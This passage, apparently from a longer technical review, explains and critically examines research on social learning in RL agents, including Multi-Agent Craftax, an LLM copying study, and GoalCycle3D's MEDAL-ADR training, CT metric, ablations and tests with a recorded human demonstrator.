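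Following is built into these simulations, so they can't show whether it would emerge from reward, but they do help to interpret Goal Cycle. The agents there also learned to predict the consequences of their actions, yet they still became dependent on experts. One plausible reason is that they used prediction only to shape the network during training, never to plan. A learner that can plan over places it passed through while following an expert can use them again by itself.

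### A larger world, and no benefit from experts

Goal Cycle makes experts valuable by design. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) built a richer world to test whether it would offer more to learn from experts. Multi-Agent Craftax is a simplified, two-dimensional multiplayer game similar to Minecraft. Players gather wood, stone, coal and iron, make tools, eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies and skeletons. Some of the 22 achievements are simple, like eating a cow, while others require a long chain of steps. Making a stone pickaxe, for example, requires a nearby crafting table, which is made from wood. Each achievement earns a reward of +1 the first time, and gaining or losing health adds or subtracts a little. Each player sees only a window of 7 by 9 squares.

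Ye and colleagues trained experts by ordinary reinforcement learning, then put them in a world with a new agent and trained only the newcomer. Experts leave behind crafting tables, which would help any newcomer even if it didn't watch them, so in the control condition the experts stayed in the world and kept building, but the newcomer couldn't see them. In a third condition, it could see them for only the first 50 steps of each episode. The researchers ran the conditions with and without an auxiliary loss adapted from Goal Cycle.

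| What the newcomer could see | Achievements per episode |
|---|---|
| No experts | 15.44 ± 1.28 |
| Experts throughout | 14.44 ± 1.37 |
| Experts throughout, with auxiliary loss | 15.44 ± 1.35 |
| Experts for the first 50 steps | 14.68 ± 1.31 |
| Experts for the first 50 steps, with auxiliary loss | 15.12 ± 1.29 |
| (The experts themselves) | 15.84 ± 1.78 |

Seeing the experts made no detectable difference. To sum this up, Ye and colleagues adapted the *CT metric*, the score for cultural transmission that Bhoopchand and colleagues devised for GoalCycle3D:

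$$\text{CT} = \frac{(A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}})/2 \;-\; A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

$E$ is the expert's score, and the three $A$s are the newcomer's scores when the expert is visible for the whole episode, for none of it, and for the first part. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. The newcomers got −0.056 without the auxiliary loss and −0.010 with it, each with an error of about 0.08.

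Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods have little ability to pick up skills from others in a world of this kind. Their results support only a weaker conclusion, because a newcomer that couldn't see the experts already scored 15.44, and the experts themselves scored 15.84. If the newcomers had matched the experts in both conditions, the CT metric would have been $(15.84-15.44)/15.84$, or about 0.025, which is well within the error. The test could therefore have detected only a learner that greatly surpassed its experts. In Goal Cycle the gap was far larger, since agents alone got stuck at a score of one point. Ye and colleagues mention a much stronger player of the single-player game, which completes about 90% of the achievements after a billion steps of training, ten times as many as they used. An expert that strong would have left the newcomer more to learn.

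The auxiliary loss also differed, because the newcomer performed worse in this world when it predicted its own surroundings. It instead predicted only the other players' positions and possessions, so the loss gave the network nothing to learn from when no other player was in view. The players were seldom close together because they drifted apart as they looked for resources. When Ye and colleagues gave them a bonus for staying within sight of one another, they stayed closer but earned less from the game itself. The researchers suggest that staying together leaves a player with less food, stone and time to explore, and that the player gains no skills in return unless it knows how to learn from what it sees.

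Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) also found that each player earned less reward as more players were added. They used *Multi-Agent Craftax*, a separate benchmark with almost the same name. Part of the drop came from a shared reward, which made it hard to tell whose action had earned a point. But even when every player had its own reward, each collected less food, drink and stone as the group grew. The researchers did not test learning from experts.

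The players in Ye's world did help one another in a different way. In a group of four that all learned from scratch, players used a crafting table that somebody else had built more than 90% of the time, compared with about 75% if they had picked tables at random. A second table earns its builder nothing, so it makes sense to use one that is already there. Players in groups were also more likely than lone players to reach some of the harder achievements, such as placing a furnace or collecting coal. This isn't social learning in the sense used here, because a player can use a table without ever having watched its builder, but someone who looked only at the scores of groups and individuals could easily mistake it for that.

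Changing the players' rewards didn't help either. A reward shared by the whole group lowered the number of achievements, probably because each player's reward then depended less on its own actions. Rewarding players for attacking one another also lowered the number of achievements, and it drove the players further apart.

### When everyone can wait for someone else

In Goal Cycle, two trained experts were always present to make the first guess. If all the agents were equally skilled, each might prefer to wait for another to guess first. Copying helps the individual who does it, but if everyone copies, nobody discovers anything new, a problem biologists and economists have studied for decades.

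*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) examined it with large language models instead of small networks. In each of 100 rounds, ten copies of the same model each chose among 25 options with different average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at one other agent's choice and payoff from the previous round. Each agent worked for its own reward, and its weights stayed fixed. All its reasoning in a round had to fit within 4,096 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so an agent that thought too long about whom to watch could run out of tokens before choosing an option.

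A simple hand-written rule treated each possible source of information, including itself, as an option to try. Over the 100 rounds, it earned about 26 points more than the same kind of rule without access to others. By contrast, none of the three language models earned clearly more than solo copies that had used the same number of tokens. All three also earned less reward per token, by 30% to 52%, though only the largest drop was statistically reliable.

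For GPT-OSS-20B, the model with the largest drop, a copied option was better than anything the agent had found for itself in 93% of comparable cases, so poor choices of whom to copy did not cause the drop. But the groups quickly converged on good options that someone had already found, and tried far fewer of the rest. Jha and colleagues then tried reserving half of each budget for the choice itself and, in a separate test, forcing agents to try something new in a random 15% of cases, but neither change closed the gap.

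In another experiment, the agents wrote instructions for themselves and could copy and revise one another's. One model found useful instructions sooner with access to its peers' instructions, and another used a third fewer tokens to learn, but neither clearly outperformed independent learners at the same cost. By the end, most of the instructions in each group descended from one or two of that group's earliest revisions.

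## GoalCycle3D: how an agent was trained to copy and remember

The social learners in Goal Cycle followed experts well, but they couldn't watch a route, lose sight of the expert and carry on from memory in the same episode. Bhoopchand and colleagues built GoalCycle3D and a training method to produce an agent that could. They kept the grid world's puzzle, a set of goals in an unknown order, but changed most of the rest, including the demonstrator. The expert bot in GoalCycle3D receives the order from the environment, whereas experts in Goal Cycle had to guess it like everyone else.

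### Spheres, loops and guesses

Each world is a square of uneven ground, between 16 and 37 metres wide. A program generates the terrain and scatters obstacles over it at random, within limits that the researchers set. The agent has to walk round upright obstacles and jump over or crouch under horizontal ones. Obstacles also block the agent's laser beams, so they can hide a sphere or the demonstrator. At every step the agent sets five numbers between −1 and 1, which control walking, sidestepping, two kinds of rotation, and jumping or crouching, and its body has inertia. Reaching the next goal takes a long series of well-judged actions, whereas on the grid it took a few moves.

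The correct order is a loop through all $n$ spheres, and the agent earns reward for following it in either direction. From any starting sphere there are $(n-1)!$ orders in which to visit the others, and two of them are right, so the chance of guessing a correct order is

$$P(\text{correct order}) = \frac{2}{(n-1)!}$$

This gives 1/3 for four spheres, 1/12 for five and 1/60 for six. For three spheres it gives 1, because three points form only one loop when direction doesn't matter. The game therefore always has at least four spheres.

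As in Goal Cycle, the first sphere always earns +1, and so does each one that continues the loop. A wrong sphere earns −1, and the player must then continue as if that sphere were its first. Re-entering the sphere it has just left earns 0, so a player can't collect points by stepping in and out. Shuttling between two neighbouring spheres also earns little. Bhoopchand and colleagues tested this with a bot in a four-sphere game, and it averaged 1.2 points, compared with 20.4 for going round the full loop.

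### A score for what the demonstrator adds

The game score alone can't show whether an agent has learned from the bot, because an agent that solved the puzzle by itself would also score well. The CT metric, which Ye and colleagues later borrowed for Multi-Agent Craftax, averages two gains over the agent's score alone, $A_{\text{solo}}$. One is the gain with the expert present throughout, when the agent scores $A_{\text{full}}$. The other is the gain when the expert leaves halfway through the episode, when the agent scores $A_{\text{half}}$. Each gain $g$ is a share of the expert's score $E$:

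$$\text{CT} = \frac{g_{\text{full}} + g_{\text{half}}}{2}, \qquad g_x = \frac{A_x - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

Three idealised agents give the metric its reference points:

| Agent | $A_{\text{solo}}$ | $A_{\text{full}}$ | $A_{\text{half}}$ | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $S$ | $S$ | $S$ | 0 |
| Pure follower | 0 | $E$ | $E/2$ | 0.75 |
| Follower that remembers | 0 | $E$ | $E$ | 1 |

The pure follower matches the expert while the expert is visible and earns nothing afterwards, so its gains are 1 and $\tfrac12$, which average 0.75. The follower that remembers performs just as well after the expert leaves, so both of its gains are 1.

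Values in between are harder to interpret. As *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges, the metric doesn't clearly distinguish perfect following from a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect recall. An agent that earns 80% of the expert's score while following and 60% while working from memory has $A_{\text{full}} = 0.8E$ and $A_{\text{half}} = 0.7E$. If it earns nothing alone, its value on the metric is also 0.75.

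A value of 0 is also ambiguous, since $S$ in the table can then be anything. An agent that never scores a point gets 0, and so does one that plays perfectly whether or not it has help. Ye and colleagues' newcomers got values near 0, even though their game scores alone were almost as high as their experts'. The metric therefore means little without the game score.

Bhoopchand and colleagues computed CT in two settings. *Training CT* uses the agent's current training tasks, with the bot as the expert. *Evaluation CT* uses a fixed set of held-out tasks, with a recorded human player as the expert.

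### Taking the recipe apart

The researchers call their full recipe MEDAL-ADR, after memory, an expert, dropout, an attention loss and automatic domain randomisation (ADR). They tested each part by training agents without it, which is called ablation, and averaged the results over ten seeds. For every ablation except that of ADR, they used worlds of 20 by 20 metres with five spheres and hardly any obstacles.

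The agent learns with MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation), an actor-critic algorithm. In each situation, MPO samples 100 actions from the current policy, and the critic estimates the long-run reward $Q$ that each would bring. MPO then moves the policy towards the better actions, weighting each in proportion to $e^{Q/\eta}$, where a smaller $\eta$ favours the best actions more sharply. It also limits the size of each change to protect the policy from errors in the critic's estimates. Like the algorithms in the earlier experiments, MPO doesn't refer to other players.

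**The expert.** Agents that trained without a bot learned to avoid the spheres and scored zero. They gave up even the guaranteed point for the first sphere, which lone agents in Goal Cycle had collected. The average reward for guessing helps explain why. In a game with five spheres, two of the four that remain after the first are its neighbours on the loop, so a random choice is right half the time and gains nothing on average. If that choice is right, only one of the remaining three spheres continues the loop, so another random choice loses a third of a point on average. An agent that can't yet use what it learns from its guesses therefore does better by staying away.

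**Memory.** The agent's recurrent layer is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which uses learned gates to control what it keeps and what it overwrites. During training, the researchers traced errors back through at most 800 steps, so the agent got little direct training in remembering anything for longer. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer of the same size but no recurrent connections, the agent again scored zero.

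The memoryless agent did worse here than the one in Borsa and colleagues' maze, which could still chase the teacher. One likely reason is that the agent here trained with a bot that kept disappearing, and had nothing to guide it whenever it was alone. None of the ablations paired a memoryless agent with a bot that never left, so the experiment can't show that memory is necessary for following, though an agent plainly needs it to continue after the bot has gone.

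**The attention loss.** This is an auxiliary loss, like the next-image prediction in Goal Cycle, but with a narrower target. Two small extra layers take the contents of the memory $h_t$ and the agent's current action $a_t$, and estimate where the other player is relative to the agent. Training reduces the error

$$L_{\text{attention}} = \left\lVert\, p_t - \hat p(h_t, a_t) \,\right\rVert_1$$

where $p_t$ is the other player's true relative position, $\hat p$ is the estimate, and the bars add up the errors along the three axes. The loss is zero whenever the agent is alone. The simulator supplies $p_t$ only as a training target. The agent never receives it as an input and has to work it out from its laser beams, so it can do without this information after training.

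*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that a loss for estimating the other player's present position worked better than one for estimating a past or future position. The researchers didn't try predicting one step ahead, as in Goal Cycle, because so little changes between steps in this simulation. Giving the loss a heavier weight made agents more social, and the researchers chose a weight of ten relative to the reinforcement-learning loss.

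Without the attention loss, the agents scored zero over the ten seeds and treated the bot as background noise. This qualifies Bhoopchand and colleagues' claim that an agent may learn cultural transmission "purely from individual reward". The reward contains nothing about the bot, and the researchers do add that the agent needs certain built-in biases. But in this world, reward had no effect until they also directed the network towards the other player, using a signal from outside the agent's own senses. They suggest that a simpler environment or a stronger learning algorithm might make the loss unnecessary.

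### Hiding the expert

*Expert dropout* is the part with no counterpart in the earlier work. Borsa and colleagues and Ndousse and colleagues also removed the demonstrator, but for whole episodes. An agent that spends a whole episode alone can rely only on what is in its weights. If the demonstrator leaves partway through, the agent can benefit from remembering what it just saw.

Let $e_t$ be 1 when the bot is visible at step $t$ and 0 when it is hidden. At each step the environment flips this value with a small probability $p$:

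$$e_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 - e_t & \text{with probability } p \\ e_t & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

The bot is therefore visible about half of the time, and each appearance or absence lasts $1/p$ steps on average. The main training run started with $p = 20/1800$, or about twenty switches per episode with an average of 90 steps between them. The agent's discount factor is 0.99387 per step, so a reward loses half its value in about 113 steps. Absences are therefore typically short enough that the rewards for remembering keep much of their value.

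Agents that trained with a permanently visible bot scored higher than the others early in training, because they could always rely on it. Their CT ended up lower, both in training and on the held-out tasks, because they couldn't continue once the bot was gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues treat this variant as a stand-in for the method of Ndousse and colleagues. The match is rough, since the auxiliary loss, the algorithm and the world all differ, but the agents developed the same dependence that Ndousse and colleagues had found on the grid.

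Three of the four ablations so far ended at zero. These results show that the recipe fails in this world when any one of those three parts is missing, but they can't rank the parts, because an agent that never starts learning gets the same lowest score whichever part was removed. The researchers plotted means with standard deviations over the ten seeds, along with the best seed. The means need some caution, because they can hide the kind of split between success and failure that Goal Cycle produced.

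### Four phases in an unchanging world

Before making the worlds harder, the researchers trained an agent with memory, dropout and the attention loss on one kind of task, an empty 20-by-20-metre world with four spheres. The positions and the order still changed in every episode. Training went through four phases, visible in the training CT.

In the first phase the agent learned to move and explored, but its score rose little. In the second phase it began to follow the bot, and CT rose to 0.75, the value for a pure follower. In the third phase it started to remember the loop and kept going round it when the bot was hidden, so CT approached 1 and the score kept rising. In the last phase CT fell back towards 0 because the agent no longer needed the bot, while the score continued to rise. The agent tried out spheres, worked out the loop from the points it gained and lost, and then completed it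 more efficiently than the bot.

Why would an agent that has learned to copy stop doing so? With four spheres, the bot's knowledge is worth very little to a player that can experiment. Only three different loops run through four spheres, and a player that draws the right conclusions can tell them apart with at most one mistake. Suppose that it enters A and then B. If B is wrong, then B must lie opposite A, which settles the loop. If B is right, the next sphere is either C or D, and one attempt shows which. The chance of making the single mistake is

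$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The agent gains a point for a right sphere and loses a point for a wrong one, so each mistake leaves its score two points lower than a right choice would. Not knowing the order therefore lowers the score by about 1.3 points per episode, while a bot that knows the order can collect around 20.

Following the bot also makes the agent's route longer. For ease of programming, the bot always walks through the centre of each sphere, although touching the edge is enough to score. The spheres are 4.5 metres across in a world 20 metres wide, so the extra distance adds up over many laps. Once an agent can navigate, remember and draw conclusions from its own reward, it earns more by choosing its own path.

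Bhoopchand and colleagues describe copying as a bridge to this ability to experiment, since agents trained without a bot never acquired it. The description fits the sequence of phases. While following the bot, the agent experiences long runs of correct spheres, which a beginner alone almost never sees, and learns that its points depend on the order. Learning to remember then gives it a way to store an order it has discovered for itself.

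Their evidence for this is limited, however. The four phases come from one representative seed. The lone agents in the comparison also played a harder game, with five spheres instead of four, so their chance of guessing a correct order was 1 in 12 instead of 1 in 3. A demonstrator may not be necessary, either. A gradually rising penalty was enough for the experts in Goal Cycle, and it might have worked for a lone agent here too.

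### Making the tasks harder as the agent improves

The researchers wanted to study copying, so they avoided the fourth phase. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, they explain that they did this for expediency and call the phase a rich subject for later work. They hypothesized that copying lasts only as long as the bot knows something the agent can't easily do without. They therefore had to keep the tasks hard enough for the bot to remain useful, but not so hard that the agent could no longer follow it.

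ADR does this automatically. OpenAI researchers had developed it for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. ADR describes each task by a list of parameters, gives each parameter a range, and moves the ends of the ranges according to how well the agent performs. GoalCycle3D has seven parameters. Two control how bumpy the ground is, and the table shows the other five, including the ranges the agent had reached when the researchers selected it for testing.

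| Parameter | Starting value | Permitted range | Range reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the world (metres) | 20 | 20 to 32 | 20 to 26 |
| Flat obstacles per square metre | 0.0001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.0001 to 0.0024 |
| Upright obstacles per square metre | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.0255 |
| Speed of the bot | 11 | 7 to 14 | 9.0 to 13.7 |
| Dropout switches per 1,800 steps | 20 | 2 to 40 | 2 to 40 |

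The last two rows concern the bot. At the low end of the last row, the bot is absent for an average of 900 steps at a stretch. At the high end, the agent sees the bot for only about 45 steps at a time. The curriculum therefore makes the bot less dependable as well as the terrain more difficult.

Every ten minutes the system draws new parameters, and the agent then plays 30 to 50 episodes with them. In some of these draws it sets one parameter to the very end of its range, for example the width to the largest value allowed so far. It also runs the three special episodes that the CT metric requires. Let $\bar c$ be the average training CT at the upper end $\phi^H$ of some range, and $\Delta$ the size of one step. The rule is

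$$\phi^H \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi^H + \Delta & \text{if } \bar c > 0.85 \\ \phi^H - \Delta & \text{if } \bar c < 0.75 \\ \phi^H & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and its mirror image applies to the lower end. Suppose that the agent reaches a CT of 0.9 in worlds 20 metres wide. The upper end moves to 21 metres, and some of the next worlds are slightly larger than any that the agent has seen. If its CT at 21 metres then drops to 0.7, the range shrinks again. The lower threshold equals the score of a pure follower, so tasks don't get harder at a boundary where the agent does no better than that.

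The original form of ADR adjusted the ranges based on the agent's score. That would have worked badly here, because even a perfect player scores less in a large world, where the spheres are further apart. The CT metric avoids this problem by dividing by the expert's score.

### How ADR held off independence

The cleanest test is a run in which ADR controlled only the width of the world. The worlds began at 16 by 16 metres, and the agent went through the first three phases as before. When its CT passed this run's threshold of 0.8, ADR began to widen the worlds, eventually to 37 metres. CT rose to nearly 1 and then stayed above 0.7 until the end of the run. Bhoopchand and colleagues write that the agent "no longer enters phase 4".

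In a larger world the order is no harder to guess, but each wrong sphere means a longer walk. The agent also has to get better at navigating each time the world grows. The bot knows both the order and the way to each sphere. In the main run the puzzle was also harder, because the agent never trained on games with four spheres. Five spheres can be visited in twelve different loops, compared with three for four spheres, so an agent playing alone has to make more mistakes before it knows the right one.

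The timing of the expansion matters because the rule depends only on CT. CT at a boundary can fall because the agent has lost track of the bot or because it no longer needs the bot, and in both cases the rule makes the tasks easier. If the agent is becoming independent, easier tasks would only speed up that change. ADR works because it starts to widen the ranges in the third phase, when copying is most useful, so the agent faces new kinds of task before it has mastered any one kind. It is less clear whether ADR prevents independence or postpones it. The worlds in the simpler run stopped growing at 37 metres, and a much longer run might still have reached the fourth phase.

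In the main run, with all seven parameters, the agent needed about 100 hours to learn to follow and remember in the simplest worlds. The ranges then began to widen, and its results on the held-out tasks dipped sharply. ADR paused the expansion until the agent recovered, at around 150 hours. After 200 hours, the maximum permitted world size dropped abruptly and remained unstable for a long time. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* attributes this to ADR adjusting each range independently, so several moderate increases may add up to a task that is too hard.

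For the ablation of ADR, the researchers compared three ways of presenting the same difficulties, again with ten seeds each:

- Agents that trained from the beginning on worlds as complicated as those at the end of the curriculum hardly learned anything.
- Agents that trained on a random mixture of easy and hard worlds, with no adjustment along the way, reached about half the CT of the full method.
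- Agents with the full method had the highest score and the highest CT.

The middle result shows that variety alone produces part of the effect, while about half depends on matching the difficulty to what the agent can already do. But copying had emerged in the simple worlds without any ADR. ADR extended the ability to harder worlds and kept it from disappearing, so the agent's lasting reliance on demonstrators was partly a result of the curriculum the designers chose. This bears on whether people could keep guiding such agents.

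### What the method takes for granted

The training method needs a competent demonstrator in every training world. In GoalCycle3D, a script could fill this role, using the game engine to find paths around obstacles. For harder domains, the researchers suggest replacing the script with earlier generations of trained agents, though they did not try this in GoalCycle3D.

The agent also has to be able to see the demonstrator, and the designer has to be able to hide it at will. The agent's laser beams reach 128 metres, further than the diagonal of the largest world, so it loses sight of the demonstrator only when something blocks the view or the environment removes the demonstrator. In Multi-Agent Craftax, players were often out of one another's sight, so a similar loss had little usable data. The attention loss also needs the demonstrator's true position during training. A simulator always has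 this, but getting it outside a simulator would require tracking equipment.

Bhoopchand and colleagues list several conditions that are easier to overlook. Episodes are short, and the correct order stays the same throughout each one, so what the agent memorises stays correct until its memory is wiped. All the spheres are visible, a first reward is easy to find, and scoring doesn't require fine control of the body. The agent can also recover from any mistake. If it follows the bot clumsily and strays into the wrong sphere, it loses one point and can rejoin the loop at once, so it can make the thousands of bad attempts from which it learns to follow well. If one wrong move ended the episode or broke something, those attempts would be much more damaging, and an early learner might seldom survive long enough to discover that watching the demonstrator helps.

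The researchers expect similar methods to work in other tasks that consist of a repeated sequence of choices, such as cooking and navigation. Cooking doesn't meet some of their own conditions, though, because it requires fine control of the hands and some mistakes, such as burning a sauce, can't be undone.

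## GoalCycle3D: how the trained agent copied bots and a person

Bhoopchand and colleagues fixed the agent's weights at one point in its training and tested it in new episodes. Their rule for choosing that point required the ranges of the training tasks to have widened by a set amount and training CT to average at least 0.80. They didn't use the tests with a recorded person to choose it.

### After the expert leaves

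To test the agent's memory, Bhoopchand and colleagues ran episodes of 9,000 steps, five times as long as those in training, and divided each into ten trials of 900 steps. The expert, either a bot or a recorded person, accompanied the agent in the first trial and was absent from the other nine. Nothing else changed between trials, and the agent kept its memory throughout. An agent that can only follow should score close to zero from the second trial on.

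The comparison agent had trained with a bot that never left, and it couldn't continue the task in the second trial, when the bot was gone. The full agent could, and it kept performing well for what the researchers call "several trials". The second trial was similar to its training, since two trials last exactly as long as a training episode and ADR had already exposed the agent to long absences. Everything after step 1,800 was new to it.

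Only the full agent had trained with ADR, so expert dropout was not the only difference between the two agents. Dropout is still the likelier cause of the gap, because in the earlier ablation, where it was the only difference, the agent trained with a permanently visible bot also failed to continue alone.

The test doesn't show how long the agent can store a demonstration without using it. Each lap the agent completes alone repeats the same order and earns it points, so its own behaviour may keep refreshing its memory. Holding the agent still for a few hundred steps after the expert leaves would test storage better. This may not matter much for a repetitive task, but it would matter if a person showed an agent in the morning how to do something it needed to do in the afternoon.

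### Which way round the loop

An agent can score higher beside an expert without copying anything. It might have learned to explore boldly whenever another player is present and to stay put otherwise, so any companion would raise its score. To rule this out, the researchers used a method from animal research, which *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* attributes to a 1965 study of budgerigars by Dawson and Foss. The subjects face a task with two solutions. Half of them watch a demonstration of one solution, and the other half watch the alternative. If they mostly use the solution they saw, the demonstration has probably influenced them.

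Every game in GoalCycle3D has two such solutions, one for each direction round the loop. The researchers ran episodes in pairs, with the bot going one way in the first and the opposite way in the second. They counted the loops that the agent completed correctly in 1,000 trials, and all of them ran in the bot's direction.

An agent that ignored the bot's direction would have matched it about half the time. Because the episodes are paired, this holds even for an agent with a strong preference of its own, which would match the bot in only one episode of each pair. If the trials are independent, 1,000 trials without a mismatch imply, with 95% confidence, that the true mismatch rate is below about 0.3%.

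This shows that something about the bot's movement affected what the agent did. The agent wasn't just exploring boldly because it had a companion, or following a route stored in its weights. Nor could it have worked out the loop purely from its own points, since the points are the same in both directions.

It is less clear how much the agent learned from the bot. A loop can run in only two directions, while a game with five spheres has 24 possible orders when direction counts. An agent that saw the bot walk from one sphere to the next and found the remaining spheres by trial and error would still complete its loops in the bot's direction. The 100% is not a success rate, because the researchers counted only correct loops and left out the agent's mistakes.

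Other results make such limited copying unlikely. In one episode that the researchers plotted, the agent couldn't solve the task without a bot. In flat, empty worlds with five spheres, its score after the bot left matched what perfect recall would achieve, which leaves little room for trial and error. When a bot demonstrated a wrong route, the agent kept to that route after the bot left.

While the bot is present, an agent can match its direction just by following it, so the loops the agent completed alone are more informative. The agent matched the bot's direction in those loops too. However, the researchers counted only visits to spheres, so the test did not measure whether the agent copied how the bot moved.

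### Harder worlds and longer loops

The researchers next varied the world, the game and the bot. In each of these tests the bot was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the last 900. Let $f$ be the agent's score in the first half as a share of the expert's score over 900 steps, and $r$ its score in the second half as a share of the same amount. The *normalised score* is their sum:

$$N = f + r$$

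An agent that follows perfectly gets a value of 1 if it remembers nothing and 2 if it remembers perfectly. A value of 1.5 could mean perfect following and half-successful recall, or 75% success at both.

Where they could, the researchers also went 20% beyond the limits of the training tasks.

| What varied | Range in training | Further values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the world (metres) | 20 to 26 | 18 to 19, 26 to 31 | Score falls gradually as width increases |
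| Upright obstacles per square metre | 0 to 0.0255 | 0.026 to 0.031 | Stable, except at the highest further values |
| Flat obstacles per square metre | 0.0001 to 0.0024 | 0, 0.0025 to 0.003 | Stable, except at the highest further values |
| Number of spheres | 5 | 4 and 6 | Good recall with 4, mixed with 6 |
| Speed of the bot | 9.0 to 13.7 | 7.2 to 8.6, 13.8 to 16.4 | Good recall across the range |
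| Noise in the bot's movement | None | Up to 50% and beyond | Recall up to about 30%, following up to about 50% |

For the world tests in the journal article, the researchers changed one parameter at a time and kept the others at the easiest values from training, so the results show how the agent handles each difficulty alone. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* also reports a test in which they made the ground and the obstacles harder together. The normalised score fell below 1 when both were more than 80% of the way to the hardest values in the test. According to the researchers, the agent could still follow almost perfectly there but could no longer remember. This limit matters because a person might most want to show a robot the way in a cluttered place like this.

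Larger worlds may strain the agent's memory because a demonstration takes longer. In a flat world 32 metres wide, a bot playing a game with five spheres averaged 23.5 points over a full episode of 1,800 steps. That is about 77 steps per sphere, or nearly 400 per lap, so the agent sees the loop little more than twice in 900 steps. Obstacles make laps longer by forcing detours. The researchers suggest that a larger memory, more training and tracing errors back over more than 800 steps might help.

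The number of spheres affects how much there is to remember and how complicated the route can be. The researchers classified routes by how often the path crosses itself, from simple rings with no crossings to zigzags between distant spheres with many. The agent had trained only on games with five spheres, and it remembered those routes perfectly however many times they crossed. It also remembered four-sphere routes well, and six-sphere routes when they had no crossings. With six spheres and many crossings, it followed the demonstrator perfectly but failed to remember the route.

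The result with six spheres suggests that the agent hadn't learned to memorise sequences in general. Six spheres allow 60 possible loops, compared with 12 for five spheres, so the agent has more to store. A ring may be easier to continue because the next sphere is usually close to the last one. The researchers conclude that the agent would need to train on more kinds of game to recall longer loops.

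### A clumsy bot

The tests of the bot's speed and noise appear in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* but not in the later journal article. They took place in flat, empty worlds 23 metres wide, with five spheres. The agent coped well with slower and faster bots, including some outside the range of speeds used in training.

The noise results are more surprising because the agent had never trained with a noisy bot. With up to 30% noise in the bot's movement, the agent could still work out the right loop and remember it. With 50%, it succeeded only while it had the bot to follow. Beyond that, the bot could no longer do the task, so the agent had nothing useful to copy.

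Part of the explanation may be that the agent doesn't need the bot's exact path. A bot that wobbles on its way from the red sphere to the blue one still shows that blue comes after red. Because this kind of noise doesn't change the order of the spheres, the result is encouraging for learning from people who steer badly, but it is little evidence about learning from people who get the order wrong.

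### The recorded person

The human demonstrator was a recording of a team member, replayed with collisions turned off so that the agent couldn't push it off course. The researchers used recordings because repeating the same tests on many saved versions of the agent during training wasn't feasible with a live person. They never used the recordings to update the weights, so the agent did learn to copy without human training data.

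The person moved differently from a bot. Human players saw the world through a camera view and steered with a keyboard, which allowed only full movement either way along each axis, or none. According to Bhoopchand and colleagues, the player took a few seconds to get oriented and didn't follow exactly the same path every lap. The recorded play was still always purposeful and close to the best possible.

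The agent's evaluation CT reached 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres. What this value implies about memory depends on how well the agent followed. If the agent scores nothing alone, and $f$ and $r$ have the same meanings as before, the metric becomes

$$\text{CT} = \frac{1}{2}\left(f + \frac{f+r}{2}\right) = \frac{3f + r}{4}$$

Following therefore counts three times as much as remembering. A CT of 0.85 could come from perfect following with 40% recall, 85% success at both, or 80% success at following with perfect recall. The separate memory test with recorded routes is better evidence that the agent remembered what the person showed it, because the agent also scored well there after the demonstrator left, while the comparison agent did not.

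CT was lower in games with five spheres, even though the agent had trained on those. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to larger worlds, but their descriptions of the test worlds conflict. In the article, the empty worlds are 20 metres wide, which is within the training range, but the supplement treats all the test worlds as wider than any in training. It is therefore uncertain how much of the 0.85 reflects an ability to cope with unfamiliar world sizes.

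### What "learning from humans" amounts to

Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) later described the result more broadly in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, an overview of research by the DeepMind group behind this work. They write that the agents quickly learn new behaviours "by observing a single human demonstration". One recording was enough for each task, but a recording can show the same loop several times, and the new behaviour is always another order in which to visit spheres.

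Bhoopchand and colleagues tested only one person, from their own team, so they make no statistical claim about people in general. Other players might hesitate, wander off to look around or misremember the order. The noise tests give some evidence that the agent can cope with unsteady movement, but random noise is a poor model of a person who stops to think.

They also acknowledge that the task leaves little room for variety. Someone who knows the order has few sensible ways to play, so competent demonstrations look much alike. In cooking, by contrast, two competent people might chop, season and clean up in quite different sequences, and a learner would have to work out which differences matter.

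The test also used a recording of a person, which couldn't wait for the agent when it fell behind, repeat a difficult section or correct a mistake. A live person might be easier to learn from, but might also react to the agent in ways that no expert bot did. The test shows that the agent could use human movement as information, but it doesn't establish whether a person could teach the agent by responding to it.

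Testing a finished agent live with people is feasible, even if it is impractical throughout training. Gemp and colleagues describe another of the group's agents, trained by a method called Fictitious Co-Play, which performed strongly with human partners in a simulated kitchen. It had to coordinate with them, which is a different skill from copying them.

### A path or an order

Bhoopchand and colleagues didn't test what the agent remembers. It may store an order of colours, such as red, blue, green, yellow, or a path across the ground that passes through the spheres in that order. As long as the spheres stay where they are, both kinds of memory produce the same behaviour and score.

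To test whether the agent has stored the order of the spheres or a path, the researchers propose moving the spheres at the moment the expert disappears and keeping the order the same. An agent that had stored the order would go to the spheres in their new positions, while one that had stored a path would walk to where they used to be.

The noise results suggest that the agent did not simply replay every movement it had seen, since it would then have reproduced the bot's wobbles as well. But the tests don't rule out that it remembered the path as a series of places, without connecting them to the colours of the spheres.

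The distinction matters for uses the researchers imagine, such as a kitchen robot that they hope would adapt quickly if someone moved the spoons. A robot that had memorised locations would reach for the old drawer, and its owner would have to show it the task again.

### Two neurons

To see what the agent keeps in memory, the researchers examined the outputs of the 512 neurons in its recurrent layer at each step. They describe two neurons as clearly interpretable. The *social neuron* indicates whether the expert is present, and the *goal neuron* becomes active when the agent enters a sphere.

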